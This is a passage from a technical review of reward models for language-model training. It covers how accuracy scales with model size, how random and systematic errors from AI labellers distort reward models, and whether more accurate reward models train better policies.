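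Accuracy also depends only on the sign of each margin, so a modest shift in the scores can change it a lot. Suppose the margins on a test set follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reward model gets about 25 per cent of the items right if the mean margin is −0.2, and about 75 per cent if it is +0.2.

That argument explains a steep rise in accuracy only when the smaller models score well below chance. A model that starts at chance has a mean margin of zero. If the margin then grows in steps of 0.2, accuracy rises fastest at first, from 50 to 75 to 91 to 98 per cent. Something else must therefore be involved when accuracy stays at chance for a long stretch and then jumps.

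The test's format could provide one. The reward models had trained on full-length answers, but most test answers were a single word. A reward model might lean towards "No", which sounds cautious, whatever the statement. On a large collection of tests in the same format, Kundu and colleagues found that assistants which answered "No" to everything got roughly half the items right, which suggests that each word is the correct answer about half the time. A reward model with a strong leaning would then get about 50 per cent of items right even if the content of the statement had some effect on its scores. Its accuracy would rise only when the effect of content became about as large as the leaning.

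The invented figures below use the same standard deviation of 0.3 and a leaning of 1.0 towards "No". The first column shows how much the content of the statement raises the margin in favour of the harmless answer.

| Effect of content on the margin | Accuracy with no leaning | Accuracy with a leaning towards "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 91% | 51% |
| 0.8 | Over 99% | 63% |
| 1.2 | Over 99% | 87% |
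| 1.6 | Over 99% | 99% |

The effect of content grows by equal steps, but accuracy, in the last column, barely changes at first and then rises steeply. Nobody has shown that this happened in Kundu and colleagues' models. One of their results fits the idea, because the reward models did best on the survival set, where answers can be longer than a single word. But the 52-billion-parameter model could also handle the power questions, whose answers were "Yes" and "No", so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

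The experiment is good evidence that reward models of up to 52 billion parameters did poorly on most of these tests after this training, but much weaker evidence that small reward models can't learn subtle traits. Publishing the mean margins at each size would help, as would testing the same models on full-length answers.

### Test loss at three sizes

The Bradley-Terry loss changes smoothly with the margin, so it has no threshold. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it in *WorldPM* to compare reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained all three on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. Throughout training, they measured the loss on various other preference tests.

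On three tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as well-written answers that miss the question or contain an inserted error, the loss fell steadily for every model size. On six tests with checkable answers, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder tests, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none. Wang and colleagues call this emergence. They measured loss, so the threshold in pairwise accuracy can't have produced the pattern.

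Their result makes it more believable that a small reward model with a given kind of training cannot make some distinctions. But it is based on three sizes, with a tenfold gap between the upper two, and loss can rise even when the number of mistakes stays the same. A wrongly ranked pair has a loss of 1.31 at a margin of −1 and 2.13 at a margin of −2, so a model's loss can increase just because it becomes more confident. Some of the smaller models' apparent decline could be overconfidence.

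On subjective tests, which rely on people's or GPT-4's opinions, scores did not improve steadily with training at any model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model differed clearly from the other two, but the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models scored about the same. Wang and colleagues attributed part of this to style. Early in training, a reward model ranked 82 per cent of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57 per cent when it was shorter. Accuracy on the second kind of pair rose slowly with more data. The larger models relied less on length and formatting, which lowered their scores on tests whose labellers liked long answers. After a statistical adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the subjective tests in general but remained slightly behind on the set that GPT-4 had labelled.

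A much smoother picture comes from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, which gives a formula for the validation loss L of its own kind of reward model with N parameters:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425).

Under this law, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 3 per cent, and going from 6.4 billion to 175 billion lowers it by about 13 per cent. The two findings are compatible, because the loss averaged over a large and varied validation set can fall smoothly even if the model suddenly improves on one small group of pairs, such as those about a particular trait.

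### The same AI labels at 7 and 72 billion parameters

StackExchange votes come from people, but Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen models of 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores. This directly tests what a larger reward model learns from the same AI labels. They report style-adjusted accuracy on 18 parts of existing benchmarks for models that were not trained on the StackExchange data. The table averages these results by type of test. Its last column shows a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger dataset, about 800,000 pairs from the RLHFlow project.

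| Type of test (number of tests) | 7B, UltraFeedback | 72B, UltraFeedback | 7B, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers (8) | 68.1% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Deliberately flawed responses (3) | 79.8% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| Human or AI opinion (3) | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.0% |
| Safety (4) | 89.2% | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| All 18 | 76.7% | 79.6% | 78.6% |

The larger model scored 2.9 points higher than the smaller one on average. It scored 8 points higher on the code pairs from RM-Bench, 7 on RewardBench's hard chat section and nearly 7 on a broad test of academic knowledge. It did no better on RM-Bench's chat pairs, where the worse response contains a factual error, or on the harmlessness part of RMB.

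On the tests with checkable answers, changing the dataset helped the 7-billion-parameter model as much as the tenfold increase in model size did. But the larger dataset made the model worse on safety. Because the number of pairs and their quality both changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

The larger model also gained more from extra training data. When Wang and colleagues trained the models on the StackExchange pairs before UltraFeedback, average accuracy on the eight tests with checkable answers rose by 2.1 points at 7 billion parameters and by 3.3 points at 72 billion.

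### From 8 billion parameters down to 0.6

Developers who want a cheap reward model care most about sizes well below 7 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series provides the best evidence on that range because Liu and colleagues trained all its standard models on the same 26 million preference pairs. The four models built on Qwen3 range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares them with the 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 and with the best earlier open reward model in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which has 70 billion parameters and different training data.

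| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 8B | Earlier 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 |
| RewardBench 2, ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| RewardBench 2, maths | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 77.6 | 69.9 |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 90.3 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 97.0 | 92.1 |
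| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 86.5 | 54.0 |

The averages for the Qwen3 models rise smoothly with size, but the gains shrink as the models get larger. Each doubling of parameters adds about 2.9 points between 0.6 and 1.7 billion, 2.1 points between 1.7 and 4 billion, and 1.5 points between 4 and 8 billion.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average than the earlier 70-billion one and beats it on five of the seven benchmarks, trailing only on the two versions of RewardBench. The 0.6-billion-parameter model averages 74.4 per cent on RM-Bench, compared with 69.5 for a 340-billion-parameter reward model from the chip company Nvidia. The training data changed along with the size, so these comparisons don't show that size is unimportant. Liu and colleagues expect bigger base models to do better still and stopped at 8 billion because of cost. But the comparisons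 do show that parameter counts from older experiments are a poor guide to what a small reward model can do now. An early 8-billion-parameter version needed only about 290,000 of the pairs to overtake the 70-billion one on average.

The smallest model falls furthest behind on ties, the test that scores margins as well as rankings. It gets 34.0 per cent, less than half the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Even the Llama model scores below the older 70-billion-parameter model on this test. A reward model can therefore have good pairwise accuracy but badly spaced scores, and the spacing gets worse as the model gets smaller.

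The factuality score is nearly 22 points lower for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than for the 8-billion-parameter one. A plausible reason is that a reward model needs to have stored a fact to detect an error about it, and smaller models store fewer facts.

On RM-Bench, accuracy varies most with model size on the hard pairs, where the better response is the plainer one. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gets 54.8 per cent of these right, not far above guessing, while the 8-billion-parameter model gets 70.1 per cent. When the two responses match in style, accuracy rises from 78.0 per cent for the smaller model to 85.7 per cent for the larger. All four Qwen3 models get at least 90 per cent right when the better response is the more elaborate one. These results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that smaller reward models depend more on length and formatting. However, the earlier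 70-billion-parameter model did no better on the hard pairs than the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

The smallest model does relatively well in mathematics. It is about 5 points behind the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RewardBench 2, and both score 82.1 per cent on the mathematics part of JudgeBench. Mathematical responses usually show their working, so a reward model may be able to spot a mistake without knowing outside facts. The JudgeBench scores are imprecise, because the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 56 items, which would make the margin of error about 10 points either way. Liu and colleagues point out that their 3-billion-parameter model matches OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, on these items, but there are too few items to show that the two are equally good.

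On the PPE questions with checkable answers, best-of-N results kept improving for all the models in the series as the number of candidates grew. The only exception was the 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science.

All these results depend on labels guided by human annotation. In the first stage, people checked a set of pairs using search engines, code execution and other tools. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. In the second stage, a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs helped to filter the remaining pairs. The series shows how much a 0.6-billion-parameter model can learn from carefully checked data, but a model of the same size trained on raw AI labels could do noticeably worse.

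### Base model and training method

The two 8-billion-parameter models in the table were trained on the same pairs, but the one built on Llama 3.1 averages 85.8 and the one built on Qwen3 averages 79.3. That 6.5-point gap is more than four times the 1.5 points gained by doubling the Qwen3 model from 4 to 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model (77.1) and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (77.8) score about the same, so the gap doesn't reflect a general advantage of one family. A developer therefore can't predict which base model will be better from its size or from the scores of smaller models in the same family.

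Comparisons between sizes are unreliable when the base model changes too. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that some conventional reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have beaten models of 20 or 27 billion from the same developers, as in the earlier Skywork series. But in Liu and colleagues' tests of that series' second release, the 27-billion-parameter model averages 71.2 and the 8-billion one 69.1. The 27-billion and 8-billion models have different base models, so neither result shows much about the effect of size.

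*RM-R1* studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. It compares three sizes from one family, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The larger models finished with higher scores and improved by a larger percentage during training. A straight line fits the improvements well, but with only three points, there is little reason to trust its extension to 3 and 72 billion parameters.

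The training method can make a large difference to small models that learn from a larger one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit votes for short stories and used it to label about 22,000 pairs of stories. They then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. Each judge reads two stories side by side and names the better one instead of scoring them. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering agreed with the labeller on 60.0 per cent of test pairs. Training it to imitate the written reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised this to 64.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised it to 83.2 per cent.

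All three figures belong to a judge of the same size, so a researcher who had tried only imitation might have concluded that 4 billion parameters were too few for the task. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the labeller more often than judges that answered at once, although the two kinds also differed in how they were trained. (Larger judges generally produced better policies as well, even when the judge was bigger than the policy.)

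The labeller matched the Reddit votes on 79 per cent of the same test pairs. If the 4-billion-parameter judge's disagreements with the labeller were independent of the labeller's mistakes, the judge would match the votes on about 69 per cent of pairs (0.79 × 0.832 + 0.21 × 0.168).

Researchers also study optimisation using small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trains reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A formula with the same form describes the results of optimising against each of the three smaller models.

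### Below half a billion parameters

The smallest reward models with competitive published scores have 150 and 400 million parameters. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, built them from ModernBERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Most reward models start from chat models, which process text only from left to right. Pan gave each model an instruction, two responses, and a sentence saying which response is better, with that response's number hidden. The model's prediction of the number is its preference.

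Pan trained separate specialist models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one 400-million-parameter generalist on all the data. The table shows each model's accuracy on RewardBench, with the benchmark's two chat sections merged.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M specialists | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| 150M specialists | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
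| 400M generalist | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Conventional 70B reward model | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The 400-million-parameter specialist slightly outscores a 70-billion-parameter reward model, 175 times its size, on reasoning. Pan acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the small models are given both responses at once, while the official test has the reward model score each response separately. This could matter a great deal for reasoning, where many of the pairs are nearly identical programs, and a model given both can compare them directly. A fair test would also give the larger model both responses at once.

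The side-by-side format also limits how developers can use these models. A preference between two responses is enough to filter data or choose between two candidates, but the usual kind of reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, which the specialists don't provide. Some of their training labels also came from people. The chat specialist, for example, learned mostly from 161,000 pairs that people labelled.

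The 400-million-parameter specialist was weakest on chat, where it scored about 11 points below the large model. Extra training on ordinary conversations raised its score to 83.9 per cent. Pan suggests that larger reward models benefit from their base models' chat training, and that good public data on conversational preferences are scarce. If that is right, part of the gap comes from training rather than size.

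Models this small were easier to make accurate in one area than in many. The 150-million-parameter specialists beat the 400-million-parameter generalist overall, and averaging the specialists' parameters did not produce a model that worked well in every area. Using specialists also requires choosing which one should judge each prompt. RewardBench's prompts are already sorted into sections, which makes the choice simple, but a real user's request may involve code, safety and tact at once.

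## What do the AI labeller's mistakes do to the reward model?

An AI labeller that agrees with people on 80 per cent of preference pairs can produce a good reward model or a badly biased one, depending on which pairs it gets wrong. A reward model can still learn to rank responses correctly from labels with random errors, although it needs more data and its scores end up closer together. If the errors follow a pattern, such as favouring long answers, the reward model learns that pattern too, and more labels from the same source don't help. Real labellers make both kinds of error, but researchers who deliberately corrupt labels have mostly done so at random, which does less harm.

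### Errors at random

Suppose people would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and the labeller reverses the human preference with probability e, whatever the pair. A label in favour of A can then come about in two ways. Either people prefer A and the labeller agrees, or people prefer B and the labeller reverses it. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(label favours A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

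If an error-free label would favour response A with probability p = 0.9, and the labeller flips the label with probability e = 0.2, the label favours A 74 per cent of the time. A reward model that fits these labels as well as possible gives A a margin of log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. With error-free labels, the margin would be log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.

The labeller's mistakes don't change the order of the responses as long as e is below 0.5, because subtracting one half from the formula leaves (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5), which then has the same sign as p − 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the labels carry no information. Above 0.5 the order is reversed, and swapping every label would restore it. Liu and colleagues did something like this with some of the 14 million pairs that their filters had discarded. When they swapped the labels and added these pairs to the 26 million good ones, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model's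 average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Presumably most of the original labels on those pairs were wrong.

The table gives the ideal margin for pairs of different clarity.

| People prefer A | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
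| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

Random errors compress wide margins much more than narrow ones. At an error rate of 20 per cent the label probability can't exceed 0.8, so no ideal margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. The scores then understate how much better an excellent response is than a good one.

The ideal margins also become inconsistent with one another. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, so they prefer A to C with probability 0.988. With 20 per cent of labels reversed, the ideal margins are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. But the reward model's margin between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, about 2.1 here. The model therefore cannot match all three ideal margins, though it still ranks A first and C last.

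The labeller's mistakes also increase the number of labels needed. An error rate of e multiplies the distance between the label probability and one half by 1 − 2e, so a researcher needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to be equally sure which response people prefer. This is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20 per cent, 6 times at 30 and 25 times at 40. AI labels are cheap, so a developer can often afford the extra ones.

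### Errors with a pattern

Developers usually quote how often an AI labeller agrees with people, but that figure doesn't show whether the labeller's mistakes are random or systematic. Two labellers could each agree with people on 80 per cent of pairs and affect the reward model differently. If the first reverses one label in five at random, a capable reward model trained on enough of its labels would still rank nearly everything correctly. The second might be wrong whenever the better answer is the shorter one, which happens in a fifth of pairs, and right otherwise. A reward model trained on enough of those labels would rank the same fifth wrongly every time, and further training would widen the wrong margins.

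A reward model can only learn an error that depends on something in the text. If a labeller is wrong because of an obscure false belief, a small reward model may be unable to reproduce the mistake, and the wrong labels then act much like random errors. The model is more likely to reproduce errors based on length or formatting, which are among the easiest features to learn.

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, measured how easily such features sway AI judges. They took pairs of answers matched in quality, altered one answer in each pair, and counted how often the judge's verdict changed. To test for an effect of order, they swapped the answers without altering either. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5, one family of open models.

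| Change | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 66% | 56% | 46% | 40% |
| Filler text added | 41% | 12% | 11% | 3% |
| Headings, bullet points and emojis added | 16% | 18% | 20% | 16% |
| Fake or irrelevant citations added | 17% | 12% | 13% | 18% |

The larger judges resisted padding well and were less affected by the order of the responses, but formatting and fake citations swayed the largest judge about as often as the smallest. These judges are much smaller than the labellers developers normally use, so the rates probably don't apply to those labellers, but the table suggests that a bigger labeller removes some biases and leaves others. Asking twice, with the order reversed, corrects for order but not for the other three biases, because the misleading feature is in the response itself.

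In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) use one probability for the human preference on a pair and another for the AI labeller's preference, and call the labels biased wherever the two differ. If people prefer a short, correct answer with probability 0.9 and the labeller prefers it with probability 0.3, human labels would lead to a margin of 2.20 in favour of the short answer, and AI labels to a margin of −0.85. Adding more AI labels brings the fitted margin closer to −0.85.

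One way to correct for the labeller's mistakes is to use some pairs that both people and the labeller have judged. The developer computes the training loss on all the AI labels, uses the doubly labelled pairs to estimate how much the loss with AI labels differs from the loss with human labels, and subtracts that difference. The same method can correct a simple percentage. Suppose the labeller favours the longer answer in 70 per cent of 100,000 pairs. People have also judged 1,000 of those pairs, and they favour the longer answer in 55 per cent of them, while the labeller favours it in 70 per cent. Subtracting the 15-point difference gives a corrected figure of 55 per cent for the whole set. The precision of the correction depends on the 1,000 doubly labelled pairs, so labelling another million pairs with AI wouldn't improve it.

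Xia and colleagues' theorem has the same structure. They bound how far a policy trained with the correction can fall short of the best possible one. Up to a constant, and leaving out a term for differences between the two sets of responses, the bound is

√(v/N) + √(vν/n),

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, ν the rate at which the two disagree, and v a measure of how flexible the policy is. More AI labels shrink only the first part. The second part shrinks with more human labels or with a labeller that disagrees with people less often. For human labels alone it would be √(v/n), so if the labeller disagrees with people on 20 per cent of pairs, 1,000 human labels count for as much in this part as 5,000 would without the AI labels.

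Their experiments are less informative about bias than the theory, because they simulated the AI labeller by reversing 40 per cent of labels at random. They then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. In one experiment, a 125-million-parameter model learned to write positive film reviews by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. A sentiment classifier compared its reviews with those of the starting model. The policy won 84 per cent of the comparisons after ordinary training on the mixed labels, 93 per cent with the correction and 96 per cent with error-free labels. Given the formula for random errors, we would expect ordinary training to do this well. A labeller that consistently favoured long reviews, for example, would have been a harder test.

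### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the random case on actual reward models. Wu swapped between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human judgments on helpful and harmless responses, and trained two very different models on the result. One was DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter network that reads text in both directions, and the other was Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which reads from left to right.

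The small model's mean margin halved when 16.3 per cent of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6 per cent. Wu suggests that a model with more capacity is more robust, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The larger model's figure is also odd, because under the formula for random errors, swapping 25 per cent of labels is enough to halve the ideal margin on even the most evenly matched pairs. Clearer pairs need fewer swaps (19 per cent when p is 0.9). The larger model, with 2 billion parameters, therefore needed more wrong labels to halve its margin than a perfectly fitted model would. It may have memorised some individual labels, including wrong ones, and so kept its scores widely spread. There were only three training runs and the uncertainty was 3.2 points, so chance may also explain part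 of the excess.

Accuracy hardly moved at first. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, it fell by 0.9 points, and the small model stayed above 61 per cent until 30 per cent of labels were wrong. It reached chance only at 50 per cent. The preferences themselves changed more than that suggests. At 10 per cent swaps the reward model's preference flipped on 11 per cent of pairs, so most of the changes must have cancelled out, with some pairs going from right to wrong and nearly as many from wrong to right. (Two training runs on identical labels would disagree on some pairs as well.)

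Noise in the test labels also makes the reward model's loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with their own annotators only 63 per cent of the time, and the 50 people Wu recruited agreed with its labels 56 per cent of the time. The formula for random errors applies to test labels too, with the reward model's true accuracy in place of p. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, a true fall of 1.5 points is measured as a fall of 0.9.

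Wu also found an effect the formula doesn't cover, which is that the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels swapped half the time contain no preference for length or anything else, yet longer responses still tended to score higher. The network is probably biased towards some features whatever the labels are. Clean labels produce margins large enough to outweigh this bias, but errors shrink those margins, so the bias decides more of the close comparisons. Random errors therefore preserve the order of responses for an ideal reward model with unlimited data, but in a real one they can produce a consistent bias in the scores.

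It also mattered which labels were wrong. In two further tests, Wu swapped 30 per cent of labels, choosing clear pairs (those with the widest margins) in one and close pairs (those with the narrowest) in the other. Swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, and the small model's preference flipped on 23 per cent of pairs. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and flipped 40 per cent, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44 per cent). Wu attributes this to the reward model learning mostly from close pairs. The result is a little surprising, since a mislabelled clear pair has the larger loss and so pushes the network harder in the wrong direction. Repeating the experiment on other data would be useful.

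If this holds up, it's bad news for AI labelling, because AI labellers are probably least reliable on close pairs. Wu found a sign of this in a separate experiment with fifteen AI judges. After each judge chose a response, Wu told it that it had chosen the other one and asked it to explain why. Nine judges corrected the false claim almost every time. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of trials, and judges were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. Nobody misinforms labellers like this in normal use, but the result suggests that their weak preferences aren't very stable.

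Developers may not notice when label errors corrupt a reward model. Wu had the corrupted reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels swapped picked no better than chance. But its own scores for the picks rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the picks were improving. Statistical tests can detect the corruption, but they require either a reward model trained on clean labels for comparison or several training runs. Wu also mentions that a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset went unnoticed for months after release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

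The experiment mainly shows that small reward models can tolerate many random labelling errors without a visible loss of accuracy. An AI labeller that disagrees with people on 20 per cent of pairs could still do harm, because its errors usually depend on the content of the responses, whereas Wu's random swaps did not. The swaps limited to close pairs are probably a better guide to real labellers, and they did much more damage.

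### AI labels against human labels

The most direct comparison is still an early one by Lee and colleagues. They used the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs of responses, and the smallest, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, for the reward models and the policies. They trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the original human labels, then tested both on human preferences that neither had seen. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels ranked 74.2 per cent of pairs correctly, while the one trained on human labels ranked 79.3 per cent correctly.

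The human training and test labels come from the same project, which may explain some of that 5-point gap. A reward model trained on those labels can also learn the annotators' habits, including ones unrelated to quality, which may raise its test score. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the AI labeller's mistakes.

The gap didn't carry over to the policies. Human judges preferred summaries from the policy trained with AI labels to the starting policy's summaries 71 per cent of the time. For the policy trained with human labels, the figure was 73 per cent. When judges compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each equally often. For helpful dialogue, the figures against the starting policy were 63 and 64 per cent, and judges preferred the policy trained with AI labels 52 per cent of the time in the direct comparison. None of the differences between the two trained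 policies was statistically significant.

For harmless dialogue, human evaluators rated 88 per cent of responses from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the policy trained on human labels and 64 per cent for the starting policy. When an AI labeller disagrees with the human labels, the human labels can be the ones that are wrong, and on harmlessness the AI labels may have been better.

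Lee and colleagues also tried a much weaker labeller, the same size as the policy. On summaries, the policy trained with its labels beat the starting policy 68 per cent of the time, only 3 percentage points less than with the large labeller, although smaller labellers were more likely to favour a response because of its position. Training on human and AI labels together was no better than training on human labels alone. This is consistent with Xia and colleagues' point that adding some human labels doesn't in general correct a labeller's bias.

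These experiments date from 2023, and both the labellers and the reward models have improved a great deal since. In more recent work on the Skywork-Reward-V2 data, Liu and colleagues started with a reward model trained on a small, clean dataset, added pairs from a large pool of public data, and varied how they checked the added pairs. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the starting model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. When the AI judges' prompts included similar pairs that people had already labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with plain AI labelling.

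The AI judges were a group of strong models, each of which judged a pair several times before Liu and colleagues combined the votes. Voting removes errors that differ from one vote to the next, but not errors that the models share. Shared errors would explain why so much voting achieved so little. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges may not have been capable enough. In a related experiment, they added 12 million unfiltered pairs, but even that many didn't produce a better reward model than the one they had started with.

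In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues gave the same annotators different amounts of help. The results suggest an explanation other than people having better judgement than AI systems.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no added pairs | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
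| Full protocol, with search engines, AI assistants and code execution | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The unaided annotators added only 0.4 points. That gain could come entirely from differences between the sets of pairs, because each condition used a different set, and reward models trained on the three sets before any checking differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of the benefit of human curation came from the full protocol. An AI labeller with the same tools might provide much of that benefit, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

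### Labels from programs

Huang and colleagues tried a labeller with very little judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs that each score a response on one of ten criteria, such as relevance, readability or logical structure. The programs can't understand text, so they measure things like the overlap between the words in the question and the answer, sentence length, or the number of specific names and dates. The researchers kept the programs that did best on a few hundred labelled pairs and combined their votes, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

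They then took 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, whose original labels come from GPT-4. For each dataset, they trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one on the GPT-4 labels and the other on the programs' labels.

| Training data | Labeller | Same dataset | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus | Programs | 92.2% | 55.8% |
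| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM | Programs | 82.8% | 61.6% |

Training on GPT-4's labels gave higher scores on held-out pairs from the same dataset, as expected, because GPT-4 also supplied the reference labels there. On RewardBench, training on the programs' labels gave scores about 4 points higher, and those labels cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

All four reward models score poorly on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50 per cent and the 150-million-parameter specialists averaged 78. Of the two models trained on Prometheus, the one with GPT-4 labels ranks 39 per cent of the hard chat pairs correctly, and the one with program labels ranks 30 per cent correctly. Each average has a sampling error of about 2 points either way. Huang and colleagues give only one result per combination, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The programs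 also depend partly on GPT-4, because they were selected using pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. The evidence that program labels are better is therefore weak.

In the first row, a reward model agreed with GPT-4 on 97 per cent of new pairs from Prometheus but was barely better than guessing on RewardBench. It had evidently learned something that predicts GPT-4's labels on Prometheus but is of little use elsewhere. That may be surface features, which must predict most of the Prometheus labels, since a committee of just eight of the programs matched GPT-4 on 89 per cent of pairs. Such features can correlate with quality when the worse answer is obviously worse, but they stop doing so when both answers are well written. High agreement with the labeller on new pairs from the same dataset is therefore weak evidence that a small reward model has learned to judge quality.

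Programs have the practical advantage that people can read and edit them. When Huang and colleagues found that added formatting swayed the committee, they had a coding assistant remove the bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headings. Formatting then changed the verdict on 14 per cent of pairs, down from 23. But the formatted answer won slightly more often than before (53 per cent, up from 49), so the repair was incomplete.

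### Inherited tastes

Some consistent errors depend on which model wrote the response. Xia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and others, who found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. This bias could affect datasets such as UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged its own answers alongside those of other models. If GPT-4 scored its own answers too generously, a reward model trained on those scores would learn to favour GPT-4's phrasing and layout. The effect is hard to measure from the labels alone, because GPT-4's answers were often the best anyway.

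A reward model also inherits biases from its base model, as Malik and colleagues found when they had reward models rank responses from eight language models. If a developer uses one family of models for both the labeller and the base model, the biases from the two may favour the same responses. A benchmark with labels from that family would then fail to reveal this. Training reward models on the same pairs with labels from two unrelated labellers would show how much the labeller and the base model each contribute.

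In Malik and colleagues' training experiments, a shared labeller may have inflated a score. They trained reward models on two collections, one of about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and one of 80,000 pairs that the Skywork group selected from existing datasets. With each of five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, training on the GPT-4o pairs gave a factuality score on RewardBench 2 that was 8 to 13 points higher. The Skywork pairs were better for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question. But GPT-4o also helped to label the factuality responses in RewardBench 2, so a reward model that had learned to judge accuracy as GPT-4o does would have an advantage there. The advantage should be limited, because a second judge from another company had to agree with the labels. The two collections also differ in their prompts and responses, and either difference could account for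 the gap. Human fact-checkers could settle the matter by relabelling the same responses.

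## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A more accurate reward model doesn't reliably train a better policy. Very inaccurate reward models produce bad policies, but among reasonably accurate ones, those with higher benchmark scores sometimes train worse policies. In an early example, Lee and colleagues trained summarization policies with two reward models whose accuracy differed by 5 points, and found no measurable difference between the policies. One likely reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and reinforcement learning depends on those differences. Another is that researchers usually measure accuracy on responses unlike those the policy writes.

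### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread of scores with a quantity called reward variance. For one prompt, it is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the responses a particular policy writes:

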